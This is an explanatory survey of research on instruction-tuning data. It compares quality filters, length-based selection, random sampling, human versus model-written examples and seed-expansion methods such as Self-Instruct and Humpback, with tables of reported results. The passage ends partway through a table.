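Much advice on instruction tuning puts quality ahead of quantity, but "quality" covers several properties, and an example can have some without the others. Quality is usually scored one example at a time, unlike variety, which is a property of a whole dataset. A good example doesn't have to come from a person, though quality is easy to confuse with human authorship.

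### What "quality" can mean

Suppose a user asks why their bread didn't rise. A response is correct if the causes it names do stop dough from rising. It is complete if it covers the likely causes, such as dead yeast, a cold kitchen and too much salt. Responses also differ in length and in style, such as a friendly tone or a numbered list. A correct one-sentence answer can be incomplete, and length and good organisation don't make an answer correct.

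A response can also suit one model better than another. A model learns little from a response it would have written anyway, and perhaps little from one far beyond its abilities. Some selection methods try to measure this fit. Instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, compares how badly a model predicts a response with and without the instruction:

IFD = loss on the response, given the instruction / loss on the response alone.

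A ratio near 1 means that seeing the instruction hardly helped. The method keeps examples with high ratios, on the theory that the model still has to learn how their instructions and responses are connected.

None of these properties depends on who wrote the example. Filtering experiments compare better and worse examples from the same source, so they can show that quality matters but not whether a person must write the examples. Testing authorship requires experiments that replace human writing with a model's.

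### Keeping 9,000 examples of 52,000

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) filtered the 52,002 synthetic examples of Alpaca, the dataset used to train one of the models compared with LIMA. ChatGPT scored the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, using Alpaca's training settings. GPT-4 compared these models' answers to 730 prompts from four test sets with those of models tuned on all of Alpaca, seeing each pair in both orders. It preferred the models tuned on the filtered data on all four sets.

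Both models made the same number of passes over their data, so the filtered one also trained for much less time. A second comparison, with a model tuned on 9,000 random Alpaca examples, avoids this problem, and the filtered model beat that one too. ChatGPT's scores therefore helped identify which examples were worth training on.

People agreed with GPT-4 about the main result. Three participants compared answers from the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64, a difference that would arise by chance well under 1% of the time.

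The gain came from removing bad examples, since using fewer good ones did not help. Chen and colleagues trained on random samples of 3,000 and 6,000 from the 9,229 selected examples, but using all of them gave the best results on every test set. About 6,000 were enough to match the original Alpaca. Lowering the threshold to 4.0 let in 39,000 examples and produced a model only about as good as the one trained on the unfiltered data.

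Filtering made less difference on benchmarks with checkable answers. The filtered models beat the unfiltered ones by less than a point on three tests. On MMLU, the unfiltered models scored about two points higher at both sizes (40.9% against 38.8%, and 47.9% against 46.1%). Either the rejected examples contained something useful for that test or the longer training helped.

Chen and colleagues also filtered Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by more than 5,000 contributors at the software company Databricks. Only 2,996 of them, or 20%, reached the same threshold in ChatGPT's scoring, compared with 18% of Alpaca's examples. These percentages may reflect ChatGPT's bias as much as the quality of the examples, because an older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's responses. But a model tuned on the 2,996 did better than one tuned on all 15,000, which shows that discarding most of a human-written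 dataset can also improve the model trained on it.

### The thousand longest responses

*Long Is More for Alignment* tests a filter that ignores correctness. The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers 46.3% of the time and those of a LIMA-tuned model 28.3% of the time. ChatGPT had given most of the 1,000 examples a score of 3.5, so Chen and colleagues' filter would have rejected them. The two filters thus selected largely different examples, but GPT-4 preferred the answers of both resulting models to those of a model tuned on the full Alpaca dataset.

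The known bias of judge models towards long answers could explain this, because a model trained on long responses tends to write long answers.

The researchers ran several checks on whether length explains the results. Their best evidence that it doesn't comes from LIMA, whose training responses were more than twice as long as the ones from Alpaca. The two tuned models wrote answers of similar length, so length can't account for the win over LIMA.

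The models tuned on all of Alpaca, or on its 1,000 highest-scoring examples, wrote shorter answers than the model tuned on long responses. The researchers first made them continue for at least 150 tokens. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 still preferred the long-response model, but forcing a model to continue after it has finished probably adds padding. The researchers then repeated the test with Mistral 7B, this time requesting a length in the prompt. Answers averaged 197 tokens for full Alpaca against 184 for the long-response model, and 143 for the high-scoring examples against 158 for the long-response model. Both judges again preferred the long-response model. This test is more convincing because the models were not forced to continue after finishing.

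In a human study with 425 judgements, the long-response model won 71.0% of the time against the model trained on full Alpaca. The researchers told participants to ignore response length, but people may not be able to do that. They did not repeat the study with LIMA or the high-scoring examples.

Another check raised the limit on how much a model could write. The best Llama 2 7B model's answers became more than a third longer on average, and its win rate hardly changed. But a higher limit affects only answers that had reached the old one, so the check provides little evidence about ordinary answers.

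The researchers' checks, which they regard as conclusive, make it unlikely that length bias explains the whole result, but the advantage is less consistent on other tests. Each model in this table was trained on 1,000 examples.

| Test | Base model | LIMA | Alpaca, highest scores | Alpaca, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, %) | Llama 2 7B | 2.74 | 2.69 | 3.16 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, %) | Llama 2 13B | 5.64 | 4.87 | 4.80 |
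| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, %) | Mistral 7B | 6.76 | 4.91 | 7.13 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Llama 2 7B | 3.95 | 3.63 | 3.96 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Llama 2 13B | 5.18 | 4.70 | 5.32 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Mistral 7B | 6.18 | 6.06 | 5.80 |

MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations on which GPT-4 grades a model's answers. Training on the longest responses gave the highest score in four of the six rows, once by only 0.01 points. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, LIMA did clearly better, raising Llama 2 7B's average from 53.1% to 55.9%, while the longest and the highest-scoring responses each added about one point. Choosing by length is therefore a simple rule that works about as well as more careful selection from Alpaca, and a more elaborate measure of quality should beat it before anyone spends money on it.

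The style of the responses also mattered. When GPT-3.5 criticised and rewrote the 1,000 long responses, the tuned Llama 2 7B's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, even though its answers became slightly shorter.

### Random choice from millions

Alpaca came from one source and contained many mistakes, so almost any sensible filter could remove some of them. Developers usually choose from larger and more varied pools. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested selection methods on two such pools. One was OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and the other was about 440,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat. Six methods each selected 10,000 examples, and the researchers compared them with five random selections of the same size. They tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on these selections and averaged scores on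 tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

No method consistently beat random choice by more than a point. In 24 comparisons, covering six methods, two pools and two models, the methods beat all five random selections 5 times and lost to all five 10 times. If the methods were no better or worse than random choice, each outcome would happen in about one-sixth of the comparisons, or four times.

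Xia and colleagues also report significance tests, in which no method did significantly better than random choice. These tests are weaker evidence because they pool scores from very different benchmarks, and the differences between benchmarks can hide a difference between methods.

Because of the cost, the researchers tested only methods in which a model scores examples without help from a stronger one. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who used ChatGPT to score examples. Even without a stronger model, one method would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 graphics processors, so the researchers abandoned it.

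Random choice preserves the mix of subjects in a pool, which a scoring rule can easily distort. IFD tended to select very short instructions from OpenHermes, averaging 42 tokens. Xia and colleagues tried grouping similar examples and then taking the best-scoring ones from each group. This raised the average score of one poor method by 3.2 points with Qwen2 and 4.9 with Llama 3. The improved scores were still no higher than those from random choice, so the grouping seems mainly to have offset the harm done by scoring.

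Selecting for length again worked well for Llama 3, whose average score was higher with long examples from each group than with any random selection from either pool. These tests have checkable answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gain. But 10,000 long examples contain more text than 10,000 ordinary ones, and Qwen2 did no better with long examples than with random ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit more from long examples.

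In all four combinations of pool and model, training on the whole pool gave better results than training on any of the random samples of 10,000 examples. Training on the whole pool also involved many more updates, but the result gives no reason to think that the models had nothing more to learn from the pools after 10,000 examples.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found one method that beat random choice. They selected 326,000 of the 5.8 million examples in the full versions of the datasets behind Tülu 2 to tune Llama 2 7B for seven tests at once.

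| How the 326,000 examples were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| RDS+, similarity to target examples | 50.9 |
| Tülu 2's own mix, chosen by its developers | 49.5 |
| GTR, similarity measured by a separate model | 48.0 |
| Random, the same number from each source where possible | 47.5 |
| NV-Embed, similarity measured by another model | 45.3 |
| Random from the whole pool | 44.5 |
| Middling loss under the base model | 41.3 |
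| Highest loss under the base model | 36.6 |
| IFD | 35.7 |

RDS+ needs a few dozen to a few hundred target examples of the tasks that the model should do well. It runs these and every example in the pool through a language model and records the model's internal state as a list of numbers. For each target example in turn, it picks the pool example with the most similar numbers. "Quality" here means how well an example fits a purpose, so it depends on having the right targets. When Ivison and colleagues used real chat requests from WildChat as targets, the average fell to 47.8, hardly better than balanced random choice. With harder requests from a benchmark called Arena-Hard, it was 50.4. In this kind of selection, a person's job is to choose a small set of requests that represents what the model is for.

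The IFD result shows that relying on one kind of test can be misleading. Its model scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, which uses a chat judge, above Tülu 2's 54.4. But it scored only 17.0 on a reading-comprehension test where a model trained on a balanced random selection of examples scored 87.9.

Several selection methods also did worse with a larger pool of examples. When 10,000 examples were selected for one task at a time, enlarging the pool from 200,000 to 5.8 million lowered IFD's average score from 38.7 to 35.8, while RDS+ improved from 46.4 to 50.5. A larger pool probably contains more unusual examples, and a method that picks the examples with the most extreme scores will select them.

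In a second pool, from Tülu 3, random selection scored 74.7 and RDS+ scored 76.1, both higher than the 73.3 of the mix that Tülu 3's developers had put together. The developers had also included data for safety and other languages, which these seven tests measure little or not at all, so their choices may have helped in those areas.

### High scores and lost variety

A model's average benchmark score can fall even when every training example is good. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models with the same settings on Tülu 3's mix and on SmolTalk, another open dataset of about a million examples. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.3% on 14 benchmarks with Tülu 3 and 51.4% with SmolTalk. Tülu 3 did better on code, and SmolTalk did better on most of the other benchmarks.

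They then had a Llama model grade each instruction and each response separately. Separate grades matter because a vague instruction often led to a poor response in single exchanges. In longer conversations, the user or the assistant often cleared up the confusion later.

In a trial, the researchers took about 100,000 examples from each dataset and kept the roughly 80,000 with the highest grades. Training on this set gave an average score of 48.3%, below the 48.9% from the SmolTalk sample alone. Requests for information made up 12% of the set, compared with 20% of SmolTalk and 25% of Tülu 3. Adding back 3,000 slightly lower-graded examples from neglected categories raised the score on school mathematics from 66.6% to 69.5% and on code from 48.8% to 51.2%. The gain on code is four problems out of 164, so it could be chance.

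The full version of this recipe, TuluTalk, has 808,000 examples. Training on it gave an average score of 51.6%, only 0.2 points above SmolTalk. The same small advantage appeared with all five base models tested, so it is probably real. But TuluTalk combines two datasets with different strengths, and the main results don't include a random mix of the same size, so the grades may have contributed less than the combination did.

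### Replacing human examples at a fixed size

All of these experiments choose among existing examples. Ashok and May (2024) tested more directly whether a person must write the examples. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, they kept the training set the same size and replaced a growing share of its human examples with synthetic ones.

They used eight datasets. Four are for fact verification, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether it supports a claim, and four are for answering questions about a passage. For each synthetic example, they showed GPT-3.5 a passage from the dataset and three human examples, and asked for a new claim with its label or a new question with its answer. They then tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture and tested it on human-written examples.

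In almost every dataset, scores fell only slightly until 90% of the examples were synthetic, then dropped sharply when the last human-written examples were replaced. The table gives the question-answering results in BLEU, which here measures overlap with a person's answer.

| Dataset | All human | 50% synthetic | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions from conversations) | 47.9 | 38.7 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
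| FairyTaleQA (children's stories) | 39.3 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv (emails and discussions) | 35.1 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new case) | 67.0 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Single figures are uncertain by several points, as CoQA's dip at 50% suggests, but the drop in the last column occurs in every row.

To test the effect of the last few human examples, Ashok and May trained on sets of 5,000 examples, of which none, 125 or 250 were human-written. (SciFact, a small dataset of scientific claims, had only 500 examples.) They repeated this three times for the question-answering datasets, and including 125 human examples improved the score in all 12 comparisons. The average gain ranged from 2 BLEU points on QAConv to 19 on CoQA. Increasing the number from 125 to 250 improved the score further only on FairyTaleQA.

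The pattern also appeared with other base models, with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writers, and in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, although the drop began at different points in different languages. With only 1,000 training examples, the results were too unstable for the pattern to appear every time.

The steep part of the curve may come from the model learning the conventions of a particular dataset. GPT-3.5 wrote longer answers than people did and copied more of the passage's wording, and both would lower a score based on overlap with human answers. A few human examples could be enough to correct this. In fact verification, where the model answers only true or false, it might learn from those examples what the annotators counted as supported.

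Another of Ashok and May's experiments fits this explanation. When they trained on two fact-verification datasets and tested on a third, accuracy fell steadily as the synthetic share grew, by 6 to 7 points in all, with no sudden drop at the end. Human examples were still better, but the first few were no longer especially useful. The large effect of 125 examples therefore seems to depend on their coming from the same source as the test data.

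### How many synthetic examples match 200 human ones

Ashok and May also estimated an exchange rate. For four datasets, they trained on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted the scores with y = a₀ + a₁ log x, where x is the number of synthetic examples. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score y*, and used the curve to find how large a purely synthetic set would have to be to reach it:

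x* = exp((y* − a₀) / a₁).

| Dataset | Median number of extra synthetic examples | Mean | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 16,905 | 17,671 | 9,711 to 22,931 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 17,333 | 3,623 to 21,944 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 281,951 | 15,129 to 813,135 |
| FEVER | 237 | 1,155 | −1,400 to 7,073 |

By median estimate, one human example was worth about 85 synthetic ones on WANLI, 30 on ROPES, 185 on FairyTaleQA and just over one on FEVER, where scores had already levelled off. The estimates vary so much because the formula turns small gains into large numbers when the synthetic curve is nearly flat. For example, if doubling the synthetic data adds half a point, a gain of three points equals six doublings, or 64 times as much data. Ashok and May advise against taking the largest figures literally. They suggest that human data may allow performance that synthetic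 data from this process can't reach.

By these estimates, human examples would be the better purchase for WANLI if each cost less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one. (Ashok and May put the ratio at 73 and state it the other way round, apparently by mistake.) Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human preference comparison costs 130 times as much as a synthetic one. At that ratio, human examples would be worth buying for FairyTaleQA but not for WANLI.

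These figures do not cleanly separate human from synthetic data. In WANLI, GPT-3 wrote the original examples and people revised and labelled them. The synthetic sets also contain human work, because each GPT-3.5 prompt included three human examples and all the passages came from the original datasets.

The study also tested only narrow tasks with short answers, not open conversation. In chat, no dataset's conventions define the right answer, so there is little reason to expect the same 90% threshold or exchange rates.

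### Human instructions with model responses

People can also write only the instructions and leave the responses to a model. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took the opening messages from conversations between people and 25 chatbots on a public website. After removing duplicates and conversations marked as toxic, they had 453,889 instructions. They discarded the chatbots' answers and had Llama 3.1 405B or Gemma 2 27B write new ones.

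Their main point of comparison was Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model writes both the instructions and the responses. Magpie's developers gave an assistant model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generated a likely request. Ma and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on equal numbers of examples from each source and scored the resulting models on MT-Bench.

| Examples | Model that wrote the responses | Human instructions | Magpie's instructions |
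|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama 3.1 405B for both | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| 200,000 | Gemma 2 27B for both | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| 300,000 | Llama 3.1 405B (human), 70B (Magpie) | 6.54 | 6.40 |

When the same model wrote the responses, human instructions scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher. Scores typically varied by about 0.1 between repeated samples of answers, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. Ma and colleagues attribute it entirely to the instructions, but they matched the dataset sizes by keeping only the best-scoring examples from their own larger set, so some of the advantage may come from that selection. Their full set beat Magpie's strongest dataset on three of four base models, but Magpie scored higher on Olmo 2 13B, 6.85 to 6.49.

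The responses made a bigger difference than the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 when Ma and colleagues trained it on the best of the original 2023 chatbot answers. Replacing them with answers from Llama 3.1 405B raised the score to 6.82. The people who typed the instructions contributed a record of what users ask, though they weren't paid for it or writing it as training data.

More of these instructions may still help. With responses from Llama 3.1 405B, the score rose from 6.20 at 49,052 examples to 6.54 at 300,000 and 6.82 at about 453,000. With Gemma 2's responses, the score did not clearly change, at 6.50 with 200,000 examples and 6.40 with the full set. Neither series isolates the effect of the number of examples, because the smaller sets contained the best-scoring examples and the larger sets also involved more training.

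The researchers then translated the instructions into Japanese and had the same two models write Japanese responses. Models trained on Gemma 2's responses scored 0.6 to 1.4 points higher on a Japanese version of MT-Bench than those trained on Llama 3.1 405B's, although Llama's responses had usually worked better in English. The best model for writing responses therefore depends on the language. The tuned models could write and role-play in Japanese but did worse on questions about Japanese history and customs. Further pretraining on Japanese text improved their scores on those questions.

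### Why model-written responses can train better

Ma and colleagues did not include human-written responses to the same instructions, so their experiment can't show whether people would have written better ones. The nearest comparison is between LIMA and Alpaca in *Long Is More for Alignment*. People wrote nearly all of LIMA's responses, while a model wrote Alpaca's. With 1,000 examples from each, GPT-4 preferred the model tuned on Alpaca's longest responses to the one tuned on LIMA. After GPT-3.5 rewrote those Alpaca responses, the advantage grew to 59.9% wins against 20.2% losses, averaged over three base models. The two datasets also have different instructions, so authorship may not be the only cause.

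Model-written responses might be better training data than human-written ones for several plausible reasons. Annotators differ in care, knowledge and style, as Dolly's thousands of contributors presumably did, and Meta found large differences even between paid vendors. A single model writes in much the same style every time, so another model needs fewer examples to learn it. Recent models also produce full, organised answers without extra human effort, while a person has to spend longer to write more.

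How well an example fits the model being trained may also matter. Language models learn from much of the same web text, so one model can often predict another's responses fairly well and needs only a small adjustment to learn them. A human expert may instead rely on facts or steps that the model lacks, and training on such answers could teach the model to sound knowledgeable without giving it the knowledge. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, the examples that the base model predicted worst were among the worst to train on. This supports the idea only weakly, because garbled examples are also hard to predict.

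The tests may favour one kind of author. In the experiments where model-written responses did well, another model usually judged the answers, and it may have scored a style close to its own higher. Ashok and May's tests used answers and labels written or checked by people, who often had the same habits as the people who wrote the human training examples. A fair comparison would give people and a model the same instructions, match the length of their responses, and have people who wrote none of those responses judge the tuned models.

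## Small sets of seed examples expanded by a model

A model can expand a few human-written seed examples into a large training set, and the set can grow without more seeds. An experiment can vary the number of seeds, the number of generated examples, or both. The best-known curves come from varying only the number of generated examples, so they can't show how many seeds a developer needs.

### From 175 seeds to 52,445 instructions

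Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tuned the base model GPT-3 on examples that GPT-3 itself had generated. The researchers and their labmates first wrote 175 tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. In 25 of them the answer is one of a few labels, and the other 150 are more open. The procedure then repeats four steps:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool of tasks, six written by people and two generated earlier. It lists them as tasks 1 to 8 of a series, and GPT-3 continues the list up to task 15.
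2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction asks for a label, after seeing 31 seed instructions already sorted this way.
3. GPT-3 writes a worked example, usually the input first and then the output. For tasks with labels it writes the label first and then an input to match, because it otherwise favours one label. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote correct sentences.
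4. A program removes unusable examples and adds the remaining tasks to the pool.

The main filter rejects a new instruction if its ROUGE-L similarity to any instruction in the pool is 0.7 or higher. Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea". "Write a poem about the moon" shares five of its six words with that instruction, in the same order, so it scores 0.83 and is rejected. "Describe the sea in verse" scores 0.36 and is kept, although the task is nearly the same, because the filter compares only wording.

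GPT-3 produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples this way for about $600. Each prompt could add at most seven instructions, so this took at least 7,500 prompts, and the average seed appeared in more than 250 of them. The prompts still differed, because there are about 37 billion ways to choose six seeds from 175. Even with 20 seeds, there are 38,760 ways. A small seed set is therefore unlikely to run out of combinations, but it may cover too few subjects.

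### Many errors, and a useful model

One of the researchers checked 200 of the generated instructions, each with one worked example. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input and 58% had an acceptable output. Only 54% passed all three checks. In one faulty example, the instruction is "What is your salary?" and the output is program code. Wang, Kordi and colleagues argue that most faulty examples could still help, because they were in the right format or partly correct.

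The table shows GPT-3's ROUGE-L scores on the same 119 unseen tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions* after training on this data and on human-written collections.

| Training of GPT-3 | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| 50,000 examples from T0's training data | 37.9 |
| Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT, an early version trained on human demonstrations | 40.8 |
| 50,000 examples from *Super-NaturalInstructions* | 49.5 |
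| Self-Instruct data and *Super-NaturalInstructions* | 51.6 |

The paper's main result is the 33-point rise over untuned GPT-3, but much of that rise is due to GPT-3's very low starting score. Untuned GPT-3 mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. An untuned T5 model one-sixteenth its size scored 25.7 on the same test. The comparison with T0's data is more informative, because those examples took far more human work and produced a slightly lower score.

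The researchers also wrote 252 instructions closer to what users ask for, such as drafting emails, and two of the researchers rated the models' answers. The Self-Instruct model did much better than GPT-3 models trained on T0's data or on *Super-NaturalInstructions*. Its share of answers with at most minor flaws was five percentage points below InstructGPT's, but with 252 prompts that gap could be due to chance. The test may favour Self-Instruct somewhat, because people from the same group wrote both the seeds and the test. The average similarity between a seed and its closest test instruction was 0.34 on this test, compared with 0.21 on the standard tasks.

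### What the size curve varies

Wang, Kordi and colleagues trained GPT-3 on different amounts of the generated data and rated its answers to the 252 instructions. The ratings improved with more data, but the gains nearly stopped after 16,000 generated instructions. On the standard tasks, the gains stopped at a few hundred generated instructions.

The smallest point on the curve is the 175 seed instructions alone, and every larger point adds instructions generated from those seeds. The curve therefore shows the value of expanding 175 seeds, but not how the results would differ with 50 or 500. The paper's appendices contain an argument that more diverse seeds lead to more diverse and better tasks, since a model that sees coding tasks is more likely to write some of its own. They report no experiment that tests this.

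Performance flattened at 16,000, but the same seeds could support better results. The researchers kept the instructions and inputs but had a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write new outputs. GPT-3 did 10% better when trained on these than on the original outputs. At least part of the flattening therefore came from the quality of the outputs, which improved without any new human-written seeds.

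That improvement also used human work not counted in the 175 seeds. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback, so its answers passed on some of what people had taught it.

### Fifteen seeds and an experienced generator

*Unnatural Instructions* used only 15 seed examples, in five sets of three. The paper prompted text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, with one set at a time to write a fourth example. This produced 68,478 examples, up to 64,000 of which were used for training. The model then rephrased the instructions, which increased the total to 240,670 without adding new tasks. In a check of 200 examples from before the rephrasing, 56.5% were correct, close to the figure for Self-Instruct. The 200 examples covered 117 distinct tasks.

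The researchers estimate that 15 such examples take a person about an hour to write, but their method used more human work than that. They took the 15 from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, whose contributors had already reviewed and revised them, and used another 1,000 examples from that collection to choose the best version of the trained model.

The generator's training mattered even more. In a smaller test with 2,000 generated examples, the tuned T5 model scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote the instructions, inputs and outputs. The score was 44.2 when untuned GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs. It fell to 4.1 when GPT-3 also wrote the outputs, mostly because GPT-3 began with a correct answer and then added repetitions or digressions.

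Untuned GPT-3 wrote usable outputs for Self-Instruct, but its prompts included worked examples, most of them seeds. *Unnatural Instructions* gave its generator, text-davinci-002, no sample outputs. A plausible explanation for the difference is that Self-Instruct's seeds showed GPT-3 how to answer, which text-davinci-002 had already learned from instruction tuning. If so, a developer can use fewer seeds partly because someone else has already paid for human data.

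For the main comparison, the researchers tuned the same 11-billion-parameter T5 model on generated data and on examples from *Super-NaturalInstructions*.

| Test | 64,000 human-made examples | 64,000 generated examples | 240,670 with rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Super-NaturalInstructions* | 54.0 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| T0's unseen tasks | 44.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| BIG-bench Hard, original format | 10.2 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
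| BIG-bench Hard, as questions | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry, a test of basic language skills | 34.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 |

The human-made examples did best on the test from their own collection, which uses the same format. On the other tests, the generated examples did about as well or better. The paper claims gains of 18 points on BIG-bench Hard and 16 on LMentry, but these come from comparing 240,670 generated examples with 64,000 human-made ones. With the rephrasings removed and the sets equal in size, the gains are about 6 and 7 points.

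The rephrasings lowered scores on *Super-NaturalInstructions* but raised them on tests with other formats. All 15 seeds came from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, and the generated examples followed its formal style. On LMentry, the rephrased data led to higher scores even at equal dataset size, so the new formats helped, not just the additional examples.

Performance rose roughly logarithmically as the number of training examples grew from 250 to 64,000, for both human-made and generated data. Neither curve flattened, even though every generated example came from the same 15 seeds. Self-Instruct's gains on the same kind of standard tasks stopped much earlier. The studies used different generators and tuned different models, so the number of seeds can't explain this contrast by itself.

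The researchers also compared the two kinds of data at equal cost, assuming $0.02 for a generated example and $0.50 for a human-made one. At those prices, $1,280 buys 64,000 generated examples or 2,560 human-made ones. Equal spending reversed the result on the *Super-NaturalInstructions* test, so generated data did better on both that test and LMentry. The human price was the low end of a $0.50 to $1.00 estimate, which excluded the cost of designing the task. The generated price came from OpenAI's rates in December 2022.

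### 3,200 seeds and half a million web passages

Li, Yu and colleagues used 3,200 question-and-answer pairs from Open Assistant as seeds in three ways to build a model called Humpback. They first reversed the pairs to train a model that predicts an instruction from a response, and used it to write instructions for 502,133 existing web passages. They then trained another model on the seeds in the normal direction and used it to grade the new instruction-passage pairs. Finally, they included the seeds in Humpback's training data.

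The seeds also depended on earlier human judgement. Open Assistant's contributors had ranked alternative answers, and Li, Yu and colleagues took English answers ranked first. A developer without such a collection would have to produce and rank many more than 3,200 answers to choose seeds the same way.

To find out what each part contributed, the researchers trained LLaMA models on the seeds, the web pairs, or both.

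| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Web pairs without grading | No improvement, or worse answers, as the number grew |
| Web pairs with the best grades | Steady improvement, but no better than the seeds |
| Seeds | Better with more seeds |
| Seeds and the best web pairs | Much better than the seeds alone |

The seeds and the web pairs seem to teach different things. The seeds are examples of an assistant answering a user, while the web passages cover a wider range of subjects and kinds of text. Adding web pairs fixed the seed-only model's failures on 41 of 251 test prompts, most of them requests for information or advice. That count doesn't account for prompts on which the model got worse.

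The researchers also marked each training example with a sentence that identified its source. The win rate was 66.5% with these markers in both training and use, and 60.0% without them. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the benefit is uncertain.

Two models tuned from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA show how far expansion can replace further human examples. Guanaco used about 9,000 examples from Open Assistant and had a win rate of 71.8%. Humpback used 3,200 from the same collection plus about 42,000 web pairs, and its win rate was 83.7%. But the web responses were on average more than 50% longer than the seed answers, which may have raised Humpback's win rate because GPT-4 was the judge. Guanaco's examples also included later turns of conversations, so the two sets of human examples differed in kind as well as number.

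Much more human annotation still gave better results. Humpback based on Llama 2 70B won 87.9% of comparisons, while Meta's Llama 2 assistant of the same size, trained with 1.4 million human annotations, won 92.7%.

### Comparing the slopes

Li, Yu and colleagues fitted their logarithmic curve to eight datasets in all, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They don't state the base of the logarithm, but a comparison of two slopes doesn't depend on it. With slope a, multiplying the data by k raises the win rate by a log k. If dataset 1 grows by a factor k₁, dataset 2 gains the same number of points when it grows by

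k₂ = k₁^(a₁/a₂).

Humpback's slope is 6.95 and Open Assistant's is 4.43, a ratio of 1.57. Open Assistant's data must therefore grow by a factor of 2^1.57, or about 3, to match the gain from doubling Humpback's. The table gives the same calculation for other datasets.

| Dataset | Slope a | Growth that matches a doubling of Humpback's data |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 6.95 | 2 times |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 5.40 | 2.4 times |
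| Open Assistant | 4.43 | 3.0 times |
| LIMA | 2.86 | 5.4 times |
| Alpaca | 1.99 | 11 times |
| FLAN v2 | 0.22 | About 3 billion times |

The last figure means only that FLAN v2's curve was almost flat on this test. The test consists of chat requests, and FLAN v2's short answers to standard tasks don't resemble the answers the judge scores highly.

The curves start at different heights, so a steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean a higher score. The slopes also depend on the quality and style of the responses. The curve for Alpaca-GPT4, whose answers came from GPT-4, is 2.7 times as steep as the curve for Alpaca. Something similar happened when text-davinci-003 rewrote the outputs in Self-Instruct.

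Humpback's slope measures the gain from adding web pairs, not from people writing more seeds, because the number of seeds stays at 3,200 as N increases. The curve had not flattened at about 40,000 examples with either the 7-billion or the 65-billion-parameter model, which suggests that 3,200 seeds were enough to keep producing useful data up to that point. It doesn't show whether 320 would have been enough.

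### Experiments that change the number of seeds

*Unnatural Instructions* includes a small experiment that compares 3 seeds with 15 at the same dataset size. The researchers generated 2,000 examples from each of five sets of three seeds, then built a mixed dataset with 400 examples from each set. They tuned the same model on each dataset and averaged three runs.

| Seeds | Score |
|---|---|
| Set 1 | 46.9 |
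| Set 2 | 46.1 |
| Set 3 | 46.8 |
| Set 4 | 41.9 |
| Set 5 | 46.0 |
| All 15, mixed | 46.1 |

The mixture, which used 15 seeds, scored only 0.6 points above the average for the three-seed sets. Four of the five three-seed sets did about as well as the mixture, but the fifth did much worse, so the main benefit of more seeds was protection against a poor choice. Three seeds might have produced more repetition at 64,000 generated examples, but this test was too small to show that.

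In *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024) varied both the number of seeds and the number of examples generated from them. They took 100, 1,000 or several thousand questions from three benchmarks' training sets and had Llama 3.1 70B generate between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The seeds were questions only, and the model wrote every answer. It wrote several answers to the same question, rephrased the question and answered it, or wrote a new question with a different answer.

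The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on each resulting set. The table shows its accuracy with 100,000 generated examples. In total, 7,500 seeds were available for mathematics, 7,000 for database queries and 3,000 for science.

| Task | What the model generated | 100 seeds | 1,000 seeds | All seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | New answers | 32.1 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| | Rephrased questions | 41.7 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
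| | New questions | 53.5 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Database queries (Spider) | New answers | 40.7 | 63.0 | 72.3 |
| | Rephrased questions | 52.4 | 68.7 | 70.9 |
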